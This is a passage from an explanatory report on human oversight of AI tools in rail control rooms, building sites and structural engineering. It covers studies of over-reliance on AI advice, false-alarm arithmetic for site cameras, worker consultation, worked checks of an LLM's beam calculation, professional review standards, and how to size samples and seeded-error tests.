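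All eight senior operators who use GridOptions completed the 11 test tasks, four of them without difficulty, and they gave it a moderate trust score of 69 out of 100. Some of the researchers work for TenneT. The test included no poor suggestions, so it shows that the tool is easy to use, but not that operators would spot a bad option.

Offering more than one answer does not guarantee more scrutiny. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two leading answers ("Top-2 assistance") raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was five points and could have been due to chance.

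AI that critiques the operator's own plan is still mostly a proposal. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes AI that gives evidence for or against a judgement the person has already made. On the bridge job, the controller might plan to send an empty train past the site at 4:50, and the software might warn that a crew has booked the track until 5:00. The controller does the thinking first, which gives the software a definite plan to check. But the software can also raise wrong objections, and a controller who has dismissed twenty of those will probably dismiss the next objection even if it is correct.

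Advice given only on request does not interrupt anyone, but the controller has to suspect that something is wrong before asking for it. It works well for comparing two routes, but it does not help when the controller has forgotten about a crew.

| Form of advice | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Little time, and a quick independent check | The operator stops looking for what the software left out |
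| Several options with consequences | Minutes or hours to compare them | The best option is missing from the list |
| Critique of the operator's plan | The operator already has a plan | Wrong objections teach the operator to ignore right ones |
| Silence until asked | Decisions that the operator usually handles well | The operator does not know there is anything to ask |

The right form of AI advice can change during a single shift. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT operators to think aloud as they worked. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but uncertain forecasts, so Koster and colleagues propose that the AI help them explore plans for different weather. In real time, the problem is clear and operators need one plan quickly, but they would still first tell the AI which region to concentrate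 on, so that they do a little thinking before they see its answer. Nobody has yet tested how well operators perform with this design.

### Trials with operators and pilots

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in a simulated control room. Forty-seven chemical engineering graduate students ran a formaldehyde plant through three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had the emergency procedures on screen. About half also had an AI suggestion box, which predicted the cause of a fault before the alarm sounded, picked out the relevant steps of the procedure and gave exact settings for the controls.

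The students with AI reacted and recovered faster, kept closer to the correct settings, had fewer alarms and found the work easier. But the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. The students with AI scored lower on two measures of situational awareness, meaning how well they understood what the plant was doing and what it would do next. The paper's abstract and conclusion state that awareness rose, but its results and discussion report that it fell.

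The AI helped less when many alarms sounded at once. In the hardest fault, the recommended cooling setting kept changing, and students had to keep copying it while they dealt with the alarms. Their accuracy fell and their workload rose. Abbas and colleagues suggest either automating such a task fully or leaving it to the operator. The same reasoning applies to the bridge. If the software recommended a new speed for each train every few seconds, the controller would be passing numbers from one machine to another, slowly and unreliably.

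The researchers treated the AI's settings as correct throughout, so the experiment did not test whether participants would follow a wrong setting. Lower awareness is a reason to worry that they would. The participants were also students, and the paper shows most group differences as averages on a chart, which makes their size hard to judge.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots a system for choosing another airport when they could not land at their destination. All of them saw the same map and table of airports. One group also received recommendations. A second received continuous hints, which highlighted possible problems at nearby airports during normal flight and in the emergency but recommended nothing. A third received these hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency. The fourth had no AI.

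In one scenario the system favoured Hanover airport, which was too busy to take the flight. The system had no traffic data, so pilots had to think of traffic themselves.

| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations only | 6 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, so the result does not show that hints are safer than recommendations. With eight pilots in each group, even the significant difference is a rough estimate. Hints were also biased, because the system marked slightly wet runways in red. Pilots who considered these runways usable still found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it made Hanover look better than Berlin.

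Pilots decided no faster with recommendations alone than with hints alone. In a medical emergency, pilots who had hints before the recommendation decided 82 seconds sooner than those who had only the recommendation, although the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Many had used the quiet part of the flight to pick an airport in case of trouble, so they only had to check the recommendation against their plan. The others had to start from the recommendation and work out whether it was sound.

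The invented railway could copy this fairly cheaply. During the quiet hours of a weekend closure, the control-room screen could show where each crew is, which trains are due and where they could wait. When the signal failed at 4:40, the controller would already have a plan to compare with the software's. In the pilot study, 30 of the 32 participants said the system's main benefit was having the relevant information in one place, a feature that needed no AI.

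### When explanations help

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI, though suppliers often offer them as the remedy. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easier to check. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also cites studies on both sides.

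The two findings are compatible. People will check an answer if checking is easy, but an explanation that takes as long to verify as the original problem mostly makes the answer more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues doubt that real tasks often meet the condition Vasconcelos and colleagues identified, but a railway can sometimes create that condition. Suppose the software recommends closing the line. The controller cannot check an explanation such as "87% confidence, based on sensor patterns and time of day", but can check "track sensor 14 shows an obstruction, and camera 6 covers the same place" by looking at camera 6.

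Newer experiments give more reason for caution. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without AI. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they accepted a theme, especially if they also saw explanations. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed roughly as much evidence as those without AI, but took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for people given a plain recommendation.

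A lower standard of evidence could kill someone if it leads a controller to accept that the track is clear, but it does little harm if the controller too readily accepts that someone may be on the track. A test that reports only overall accuracy would hide this difference. Word puzzles are very different from control-room work, however, and Benk and Miller base their claim that experts are just as susceptible on how much members of the public knew about the task.

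Replacing recommendations with evidence has had mixed results. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, partly because people paid little attention to the evidence, but it cites an earlier experiment in which the approach helped. Giving reasons why the AI might be wrong looks more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several studies in which these counter-explanations reduced over-reliance more than the usual explanations supporting the AI's advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested other aids, including questions that prompted people to reflect, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

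Explanations may be worth having for other reasons. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) gave 11 experienced and 10 student air traffic controllers an AI that proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. A heat map explaining the AI's proposals lowered the controllers' mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made both groups more willing to use the AI. This is useful if staff are ignoring good advice, but a persuasive heat map could also make them more willing to use a poor system. Cartocci and colleagues also cite work suggesting that controllers want explanations mainly when they disagree with the AI or have to document a decision. The bridge software could therefore keep its reasons one click away and show them automatically only when the controller's plan differs from its own.

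### What an uncertainty display should contain

Zhang and colleagues consider confidence figures more promising than explanations, because the figures have repeatedly improved appropriate reliance. They have to be calibrated, so that if the bridge software marks 200 recommendations as 95% certain, about ten turn out to be wrong. If thirty are wrong, the display should have shown 85%. Even a calibrated figure doesn't show which ten are wrong, so a useful display needs more than a percentage.

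- What the figure refers to. "95%" could mean that the software has identified the fault correctly, that the remedy will work, or that no better remedy exists.
- The expected effect and its likely range. In the grid system that *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes, the dispatcher sees the predicted effect of an action along with the AI's confidence, and can ask for more information or test another action in a simulator.
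- Missing or old information. A controller can do something about "no call from crew two since 3:50" and very little about a confidence figure that has dropped from 94% to 88%.
- When the advice expires. Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control*, designed a tool that checks each proposed manoeuvre for three start times: immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. It counts the manoeuvre as conflict-free only if all three are safe, and recalculates after 30 seconds.

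The display should also become less precise when the software is less certain. In the plant system that Abbas and colleagues describe, one model calculates an exact setting and another calculates a safe range. If the exact setting falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

Sometimes the software should offer nothing, but then the screen has to show why. DB InfraGO's tool passes on a plan only if it is provably within 10% of the best possible one. An empty box could mean that there was no conflict, that the software had found no good plan or that it had stopped working. On the bridge job, the railway uses a separate message for each case.

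Operators also learn things about a tool that its display doesn't show. According to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers learn from experience and from colleagues which unusual situations call for a check. They also compare one tool with another, and they are trained never to rely on tools alone. Operators have none of this shared knowledge about a new AI adviser, so the railway should collect examples of its mistakes from the first day and show them to every shift.

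### How site cameras and wearables detect danger

On a building site, the software usually has to warn somebody who is busy with something else. A camera system runs each video frame through an image-recognition model, which draws boxes around people and vehicles and gives each box a score. The software sounds an alarm if a box marked "person" scores above a threshold and falls inside an exclusion zone that somebody has drawn on the picture. To check for missing helmets, it looks for a helmet where the person's head should be.

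Wearable systems mostly use radio tags. A unit on the machine estimates the distance to each tag from the signal, then sounds an alarm in the cab or makes the worker's tag vibrate. A tag can work in the dark or behind a stack of timber, where a camera would fail, though metal and concrete can disturb the signal. The system protects only people wearing a charged tag, and a delivery driver who steps out of a lorry for a minute may not have one.

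Both methods detect that somebody is close, which is only a rough sign of danger. A marshal standing in the agreed place can set off the alarm all day, while a worker just outside the zone who is about to step backwards into it will not.

### Alarm arithmetic

In the invented compound, false alarms were already a problem when the camera wrongly flagged 1% of safe movements. Suppose the rate is 2%, which is still low, and 20 of 10,000 observed movements are dangerous. If the system catches 95% of the dangerous movements, it gives 19 true alarms and misses one. It also wrongly flags about 200 of the 9,980 safe movements, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

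At the compound's 2,000 vehicle movements a week, that means roughly 40 false alarms and four real ones. A driver who brakes, looks round and finds nobody there eleven times out of twelve will start to brake later, then look without braking, and eventually do neither. This alarm fatigue is a fairly reasonable response to the alarms the driver has heard, so telling drivers to take every alarm seriously is unlikely to cure it.

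Air traffic controllers have to deal with false alarms too. In *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, one interviewee said that at least half of the potential conflicts flagged by one tool were never conflicts, and that controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Half is a much better rate than one in twelve, but the more important difference is that controllers have time to study a possible conflict before the aircraft meet, while a driver with a second to spare has no time to check whether an alert is real.

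Raising the confidence threshold for sounding an alarm reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more people. The figures below are invented, including the share of real alarms that drivers act on.

| Setting | Real dangers flagged, of 20 | False alarms | Real alarms drivers act on | People protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 19.8 | 499 | 40% | 8 |
| Middle threshold | 19 | 200 | 65% | 12 |
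| High threshold | 16 | 50 | 90% | 14 |

The high threshold misses four people but protects the most, because drivers still believe the alarm. If drivers acted on 90% of real alarms at every setting, the order would reverse and the low threshold would protect the most, at nearly 18 people. To choose a threshold, the contractor therefore needs both the supplier's accuracy figures and evidence of what its own drivers do when the alarm sounds, which it can get by watching a sample of recordings.

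Removing the causes of false alarms is better than raising the alarm threshold, because raising the threshold also loses real detections. For example, the contractor can tie down a loose tarpaulin or redraw a zone that includes a footpath. The contractor can also keep the loud alarm for high-scoring detections and send the doubtful ones to the supervisor in a daily list. The list arrives too late to protect anyone at the time of the detection, but ten entries from the same corner are a good reason to move a barrier.

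Making the site safer also gives drivers less reason to believe the alarm. If better barriers cut the dangerous movements from 20 to 5, the system still gives about 200 false alarms but fewer than five real ones, so only one alarm in 43 is real. The barriers are still worth having, but the contractor should then review the alarm setting and should not blame drivers for reacting less.

### Blind spots and uneven detection

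A supplier's 95% detection rate is an average, and it may not hold on a site where conditions differ from those in the supplier's test. Suppose a camera catches 98% of dangerous movements in daylight and 83% at night. If four-fifths of the movements in the test happened in daylight, the average is 95%. On the bridge job, most of the heavy lifting happens at night. If three-quarters of the dangerous movements happen then, the camera catches about 87% and misses between two and three in every 20, instead of one.

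Detection can also vary between people. *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026), from Canada's Institute for Work & Health, warns that developers have trained some AI systems on data that excluded certain groups, which can bias the results. A camera trained mostly on people standing upright in orange jackets may be worse at detecting someone who is kneeling, carrying a sheet of plywood or wearing a dark raincoat over the jacket. The contractor can test this before work starts by parking every vehicle and having volunteers walk, crouch and carry loads through the zone, both in daylight and under the site lights.

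Those tests should produce a map of what the cameras cannot see, and everyone on the site should have a copy. The system also needs to warn the supervisor when a camera is dirty, blocked or disconnected.

### The workers being watched

Cameras that detect people near machinery also record who took a long break, who works slowly and who talks to the union representative. Workers who expect to be punished may leave their tags in the van, avoid the camera's view or stop reporting near misses, and the contractor then loses safety information it had before it bought the system.

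British law requires employers to consult safety representatives about the health and safety effects of new technology in good time before installing it. This duty comes from regulations dating from 1977, and parallel rules cover workplaces without a recognised union. The construction regulations also require the principal contractor to consult workers on the site. The Institute for Work & Health also recommends that employers design the system with the workers it will affect, assess its likely impact on their jobs, and explain openly why and how they use it. Its framework is preliminary and draws on existing literature, but these steps are cheap compared with replacing a system the crew has learned to avoid.

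Consultation is useful only if it can change the plan. On the invented site, the crew leaders point out that the planned camera zone covers the only dry route to the toilets, and they ask the contractor to leave out the rest area as well. The contractor removes both from the zone, which prevents some false alarms and a good deal of resentment.

There is a strong practical case against disciplining anyone on the strength of an alert, since at the rates above the alert would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. But a total ban on disciplinary use would go too far, because an employer has a duty to act if a recording shows a driver deliberately lifting a colleague on the forks of a forklift. The contractor on the bridge job therefore writes down four rules and agrees them with the crew before switching anything on.

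1. Alerts go to the supervisor without names, and the contractor uses them to change the site first.
2. Nobody uses the recordings to measure breaks, pace or productivity.
3. A manager may open a disciplinary case only after watching the recording and hearing from the worker, and only for a deliberate and serious breach.
4. The system deletes recordings after two weeks unless they show an accident or a near miss.

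Monitoring can also cause stress, which worried respondents to HSE's study of AI uses. Wearables that record heart rate or temperature are more intrusive than a proximity tag, and they aren't needed if the only aim is to keep people away from lorries. The Institute for Work & Health adds that a system should not push the pace of work beyond what people can sustain. Using software to optimise lorry routes to the minute could cause more harm than the cameras prevent.

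Abbas and colleagues trained a model on plant data, alarm records and students' actions, and report that it predicted with 95.8% accuracy which students would fail to control the hardest fault. They suggest that such a system could alert a control-room supervisor, and acknowledge the ethical problem of disclosing an operator's state. A timely offer of help might prevent an accident, but recording the prediction in a personnel file would give operators a reason to act in ways that improve it, for example by clicking through procedures they don't need to read.

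### Evidence on injuries and near misses

Showing that a camera detects people is much easier than showing that it prevents injuries. HSE's study of AI uses did not count injuries, and the Institute for Work & Health based its guidance on a review of literature and other resources, not on a trial of cameras or tags. Neither source supports a figure for how many accidents these systems prevent.

Suppliers' case studies often compare a site before and after installation, but small numbers of injuries make such comparisons unreliable. If vehicles injure an average of four people a year across a contractor's sites, about one year in four will have two injuries or fewer by chance alone. A supplier that installed its system at the start of such a year could truthfully report that injuries had halved. Firms also tend to buy safety systems after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably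 have been better anyway.

Near misses are more common, so they give more data, but the count can change even when the risk hasn't. Cameras record near misses that nobody used to report, which makes a site look more dangerous after installation. When a supplier reports "60% fewer unsafe events", the fall may mean that people are keeping clear of lorries, that somebody raised the alert threshold, or that dust has covered a lens.

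A fairer test would take a group of similar sites and randomly choose which ones get the system. People who do not work for the supplier would then judge near misses from recordings made in the same way at every site. A large contractor that had already decided to buy the system could do this during the rollout by randomly choosing which sites get it first. The comparison sites would need cameras that record without sounding an alarm, and a rule that anyone who sees immediate danger there must step in.

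Until there is better evidence, the contractor on the bridge job has good reason to keep the barriers and the marshal as the main protection. The contractor can check whether they still are by asking if the supervisor could keep the lorries moving if the cameras failed at 2 a.m. during a beam delivery. If the job would have to stop, the site has come to depend on the cameras without anyone deciding that it should.

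## Checking AI outputs and testing whether the checks work

A driver has about a second to respond to a site alarm, but an engineer usually has hours or days to check a calculation, a method statement or an inspection report. Reading the document from top to bottom is a poor use of that time. Slides on AI in workplace safety from Michigan Tech describe the most dangerous drafts as 80% correct and confidently written, but missing the precise controls that keep workers alive. They add that understaffed teams tend to judge such drafts too much by grammar and layout. The 80% is not a measurement, but the warning is sound. Reviewers need checks that do not depend on how well the document is written.

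### A review in five steps

1. Trace each claim to its source. The reviewer opens the drawing, record or standard itself and checks that it supports the claim and is still current. An AI summary of the source doesn't count. If there are too many claims, the reviewer starts with those that could hurt somebody if they were wrong.
2. Recompute by a different method. Repeating the same method mostly repeats the same mistake.
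3. Compare the output with the site as it is today.
4. Look for what is missing, starting from a list that the AI did not write, such as the hazard list that the engineer finished before seeing the AI's.
5. Record the decision. The record names the reviewer and lists the sources they opened, what they recomputed, what they changed and what they could not check.

On the invented bridge job, temporary steel beams have to hold up part of the old deck while the crew breaks out the rest. An LLM calculates the bending moment (the bending effect the steel has to resist) in one beam, which spans 8 metres and carries 30 kilonewtons (kN) per metre. The LLM uses the formula M = wL²/12, where w is the load per metre and L is the span, and gets 160 kNm before safety factors.

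The formula is real, but it applies to a beam with rigidly fixed ends, and this beam simply rests on its supports. A reviewer who checks only that the formula exists will approve it. A reviewer who works from the forces finds that each support carries 120 kN. The moment at the middle is then 120 × 4 for the support, minus 120 × 2 for the load on that half of the beam, which gives 240 kNm.

On site, the reviewer measures a span of 8.6 metres, because the crew moved one support to avoid the gas main. That raises the moment to 277 kNm. The reviewer then asks what else will stand on the deck and learns that the crew plans to drive a 60 kN breaking machine across it. With the machine at mid-span, the moment rises by another 129 kNm to 406 kNm. This is about two and a half times the LLM's answer, and checking the LLM's arithmetic would not have revealed the longer span or the extra load.

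Results from ordinary engineering software also need to be checked by a different method from the one the software used. Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures' *CROSS Safety Report* (2026) describes an engineer who found wrong data for a steel section in a structural analysis program's database. A colleague who reran the program would have got the same wrong answer, but a hand calculation using the steelmaker's tables could have exposed the error.

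A reviewer checks a method statement mostly by consulting records and people. The LLM's draft for the night lifts puts the gas main 1.2 metres from the north parapet, so the reviewer checks that distance against the gas company's drawing and the trial-hole log. The draft also plans five lifts in one 270-minute closure. At 45 minutes a lift, plus 70 minutes to secure the line and hand it back, five lifts would take 295 minutes, so the crew can do only four. The reviewer then walks the site with the crane driver and finds a stack of beams in the planned crane position. Finally, the reviewer compares the draft with the engineer's own hazard list and finds that the draft has no instructions for the crew if a lift overruns.

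Inspection results are harder to review when the software finds no defects. Suppose a drone photographs a bridge's 80 bearings, the pads on which the beams rest, and the software reports no defects. The reviewer matches the photographs to a list of bearings and finds that scaffolding hid 12 of them. The accurate result is therefore "no visible defects on 68 bearings, 12 not inspected". Tapping a few areas of concrete with a hammer and listening for a hollow sound tests for damage that photographs don't show. The reviewer can also compare the software's results with the last inspection report. If that report recorded a crack that is still there and the software missed it, the lack of reported defects elsewhere on the bridge is very weak evidence that there are none.

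### Guidance on LLM calculations

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* gives six principles for using an LLM to help produce calculations.

- Expect about as much of it as of an inexperienced junior engineer, but one who is overconfident and unlikely to ask for help.
- Give it the context, including the country, the type of structure and the materials.
- Break the task into steps. The engineer asks for the formula for one check, such as the shear capacity of a column, and not for the design of the whole column.
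- Specify the output, with clause and equation numbers, the formulas and a definition of every input.
- Tell it which responsibilities remain human.
- Review and challenge the answer, with a copy of the design standard at hand, because an LLM may invent equations.

Asking the LLM for definitions could have helped with the temporary beam, because the answer would have had to include the support conditions the formula applies to.

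The principle about human responsibilities is more out of date. The Institution wants the LLM to explain the process and a person to work through the numbers, because it says LLMs cannot reliably calculate. It bases this on an answer that GPT-4 gave about its own reliability, which the Institution checked in June 2025. Current models make far fewer arithmetic mistakes and can write and run code to do the sums, so an engineer can reasonably let them do the calculations. The moved support and the forgotten breaking machine would still cause trouble even if the arithmetic were correct, so the advice on checking remains useful, although the reason given for it is now weaker.

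The guidance tells checking engineers to treat an LLM's calculation as they would a graduate engineer's, so they must know the process well enough to see whether the LLM followed it correctly. It strongly discourages using LLMs to check designs without human review. Designers may use an LLM to look for omissions in their own reasoning, but once they issue the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer must check it and accept responsibility for its correctness.

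### Independent checks already used for bridges

Bridge engineers had a system to avoid relying on a single calculation long before LLMs. According to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*, the UK government introduced independent technical approval for nearly all road structures after several bridges around the world failed in the 1970s.

National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025) sets out how designs are checked and approved on motorways and trunk roads. A newer version had replaced this text by April 2026. The designer places the structure in one of four categories, from 0 to 3, according to the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the lifetime cost. An approval authority must agree the category. For categories 1 to 3, the designer normally also submits an "approval in principle", which sets out the design approach, the standards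 and the unusual risks, such as a leaking gas main. The designer proposes an independent checker, whom the authority can reject. For category 3, the authority's agreement depends on the checker's experience and competence. Construction must not go ahead until the authority has formally agreed the design principles. The process does not reduce the designer's legal responsibility.

For category 2 and 3 checks, the Institution of Structural Engineers applies the independence requirement to software as well as people. The designer must record which LLM they used, and the checker should not use that LLM or any tool built on the same underlying model. Identifying the underlying model takes some investigation, because many firms' in-house assistants are commercial models under another name.

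The model underlying a checker's tool matters because it may share blind spots with the LLM being checked. Suppose an LLM makes a serious mistake in 20 of 1,000 calculations. A checker who works separately and catches 80% of the mistakes lets four through. If the checker's tool has the same blind spots as the LLM and the checker catches only 20%, 16 get through, although the files contain just as many signatures.

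Using separate software does not protect the designer and checker from an error in the design criteria they share. National Highways requires the designer to agree these criteria with the checker before sending them to the authority. If an LLM wrote the criteria and left out the load from the breaking machine, two independent calculations could agree and both be wrong. The checker therefore has to question the list of loads before calculating anything.

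### The surveyors' standard

Surveyors have more detailed rules on recording a decision to rely on AI. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) has set mandatory requirements for RICS members and regulated firms worldwide since 9 March 2026. They apply wherever an AI output has a "material impact" on the service. Examples include a summary that the surveyor relies on in a report, or a recommendation about which part of a building to investigate. A firm that decides its use of AI has a material impact must record its reasons. The standard does not require a record when a firm decides there is no material impact, although that decision is more likely to need one.

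Surveyors must use professional judgement to decide whether an output is reliable. The standard defines this judgement as knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism. Scepticism here means having a questioning mind, assessing the evidence critically and watching for anything that could make information misleading. If the software reported no defects, a sceptical surveyor would ask whether it had a clear view of every bearing.

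The surveyor must put the decision in writing. The entries below are for the invented bearing inspection.

| What the decision must contain | Example |
|---|---|
| Relevant assumptions | The photographs show the bearings as they are now |
| Key concerns about reliability, including the data | Scaffolding hid 12 of the 80 bearings, and the supplier has not described its training images |
| The reason for each concern | A hidden bearing may have failed, and the software may not recognise this type of bearing |
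| Whether anything could lessen each concern | An inspector can reach the 12 bearings from a platform and examine ten of the others by hand |
| The effect on overall reliability, and whether the output is fit for its purpose | Usable for visible defects on 68 bearings, but not for approving the whole bridge |

A named, appropriately qualified surveyor must prepare the decision or supervise its preparation, and accept responsibility for using the output. If the surveyor decides that the output is unfit for purpose, the client must be told in writing, with reasons. Before the work starts, the firm must also tell clients in writing when and why it will use AI.

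Before using an AI system that has a material impact, the firm must also assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool, taking the alternatives into account. It must then keep a register of each system, its purpose, and the dates of first use and next review. A contractor using the same format should add the model version, since a supplier can change the model without renaming the product.

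The firm also keeps a risk register, which covers bias, wrong outputs, gaps in the firm's knowledge of the system and its training data, and what happens to data that staff enter. Each entry gives the risk's likelihood and impact, the plan for managing it, how much risk the firm will accept, progress, and a rating such as red, amber or green. The staff who decide how the firm uses AI must review the register at least every quarter. For building sites, they should also review it as soon as somebody finds a serious error.

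Firms that produce outputs automatically or in high volume generally do not have to write a decision for each one. Instead, they must take random dip samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output. The standard does not specify how many outputs to sample or how often.

In an article for RICS, Sawhney, Storey and Bagust give the example of an AI lease summary that misses the effect of an unusual break clause. They also report that by early 2026 a public database had collected more than 1,300 court cases involving AI hallucinations, typically invented citations. Trying to open the cited sources would have exposed most of these within minutes. The error in the lease summary is harder to catch, because a surveyor could fill in every part of the written decision without having read the lease.

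Managers may also believe in reviews that other staff never see. Tradesafe, a company that sells lockout devices and other safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in construction, manufacturing, warehousing and similar industries and published the results in October 2026. According to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026), 74% of company leaders reported that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 23% of safety professionals. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) states instead that 77% of safety professionals "do not report" a review, which could include people who didn't know whether one took place. Tradesafe has a commercial interest in concern about safety procedures, and neither article gives the number of people in each group. A contractor can check its own site by asking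 to see the last ten review records.

### When an AI agent produces the whole work package

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, using tools such as a file search or a design program. On the invented bridge job, an agent could read the survey, size the temporary beams, and produce the drawings, the lifting plan, the method statement and the programme. The reviewer would then receive 30 consistent documents.

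Agreement among the 30 documents is weak evidence that they are correct, because if the agent misread the span at the start, the same wrong span will appear in all of them. Dip sampling also works poorly here because it suits large numbers of separate outputs, and these documents depend on one another. A reviewer could check five, find them consistent, and still miss the mistake.

Small errors also accumulate. If an agent takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. The real figure could be higher because an agent may correct some of its own mistakes, but nobody should assume that it does.

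The reviewer therefore has to step in before the package is complete. Technical approval is a good model, because the authority agrees the principles of a bridge before anyone builds it. The contractor on the invented job sets three points at which the agent must stop.

1. Before the agent starts, an engineer checks the survey, the drawing revisions and the loads, and locks them.
2. Before it writes detailed documents, the engineer approves its design assumptions and compares its hazards with the engineer's own list.
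3. Before anything reaches the crew, the engineer reviews every document whose failure could injure someone and checks that the documents fit together. The agent has no permission to issue them itself.

If the span changes later, the agent has to identify everything that used the old figure, and a person searches the package for any remaining uses of it. The software also logs the files the agent opened, the calculations it ran and the model version, so if the agent says it "checked the gas records", a person can confirm that it opened them.

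The person who releases the package should also be able to explain it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* proposes locking the finished work, switching off the AI and then asking the person short questions about the work. When programming courses used similar questions, about a third of students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test. On the bridge, a colleague could ask the engineer which load governs the temporary beam and what the crew must do if a lift overruns, and the engineer should sign only if they can answer.

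### How many outputs to sample

If a share p of outputs contains an error, the chance that a random sample of n outputs includes at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% error rate and a sample of 50 outputs, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Raising it to 95% takes a sample of 149 outputs.

Reviewers also miss errors in the outputs they check. If they notice 60% of errors, the rate of errors they detect falls from 2% to 1.2%, and they need to check 249 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

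| Outputs sampled | Chance that the sample contains an error | Chance that reviewers find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
| 149 | 95% | 83% |
| 249 | 99% | 95% |

These figures assume a large supply of outputs. A small job requires fewer samples, but they make up a larger share of the total. If four of 200 documents contain errors, the reviewer has to sample 105 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the four.

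An AI system may still make errors even if a sample of its outputs contains none. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for estimating how many: if n samples contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 6% for 50 samples. If reviewers notice only 60% of errors, finding none in 50 samples is consistent with an error rate of almost 10%.

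Random sampling is good for estimating how often a tool makes ordinary mistakes, but poor for finding a rare one that could kill somebody. Suppose the invented contractor produces 1,000 documents in a year and one of them omits a live cable. A random sample of 149 documents has about a 15% chance of including that one. Reviewers would have to read 950 to raise the chance to 95%.

Targeted checks use what the contractor already knows about danger. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 documents deal with buried services, lifting or line closures, and there is a 90% chance that the fatal omission is in one of those. If reviewers read all 60 and another 89 chosen at random from the rest, their chance of reading the document with the omission rises from 15% to 91%, without reading more documents. If they notice 60% of errors, their chance of finding the omission rises from 9% to 55%. That is still too low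 for a live cable, so the crew also scans the ground before digging.

The contractor should also run targeted checks on new types of work, scanned drawings with handwritten notes, and the first outputs after a change of model. It still needs the random sample, because targeted checks cover only the places where somebody expects errors. It must keep the two sets of results separate, because errors in the most difficult documents would inflate the estimated error rate for the rest.

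### Seeded errors

A contractor can measure the 60% figure in these calculations by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in material under safe conditions to see whether reviewers find them.

The test must be kept separate from live work. If a tester moves a gas main on a current drawing and falls ill before correcting it, the error could kill someone. The hypothetical contractor copies documents from finished jobs into a separate system that cannot send anything to the site. A tester adds and lists 20 errors, including wrong figures, outdated clauses and many omissions, because a test of spelling mistakes and absurd loads would measure the wrong skill. Reviewers get their normal time and the original records, and the tester goes through the answers with them afterwards.

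Reviewers who know they are taking a test will probably be more careful than usual. Hiding the errors among real documents would give a more realistic figure, but it would be too dangerous. The contractor should therefore treat the test result as the best it can expect on an ordinary day.

Twenty seeded errors also give only a rough estimate. If reviewers find 12, their measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. A rise to 15 in the next test could easily be luck. Even so, a rough figure helps to interpret a dip sample. If reviewers find six real errors in 300 documents and catch about 60%, the sample probably contained about ten, provided the seeded errors were about as hard to find as the real ones.

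The test should also include correct material, to reveal reviewers who object to too much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* suggests treating checking as signal detection, which compares the share of errors a reviewer catches with the share of correct statements they wrongly change. Suppose one reviewer catches 18 of 20 errors but also changes 15 of 40 correct statements, while a second catches 15 errors and changes two correct statements. The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, converts both shares into distances on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. The first reviewer scores 1.6 and the second 2.3, so the second is better at telling errors from correct statements. A contractor might still prefer the first, more suspicious reviewer for documents about live cables, where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary phone call.

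### Measuring reliance on AI advice

Seeded errors show whether reviewers find mistakes, but not whether the AI changed their minds for better or worse. To measure that, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, record a person's answer before and after they see the AI's advice.

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the person corrects after good advice. It counts only cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
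- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that the person keeps against bad advice. It counts only cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

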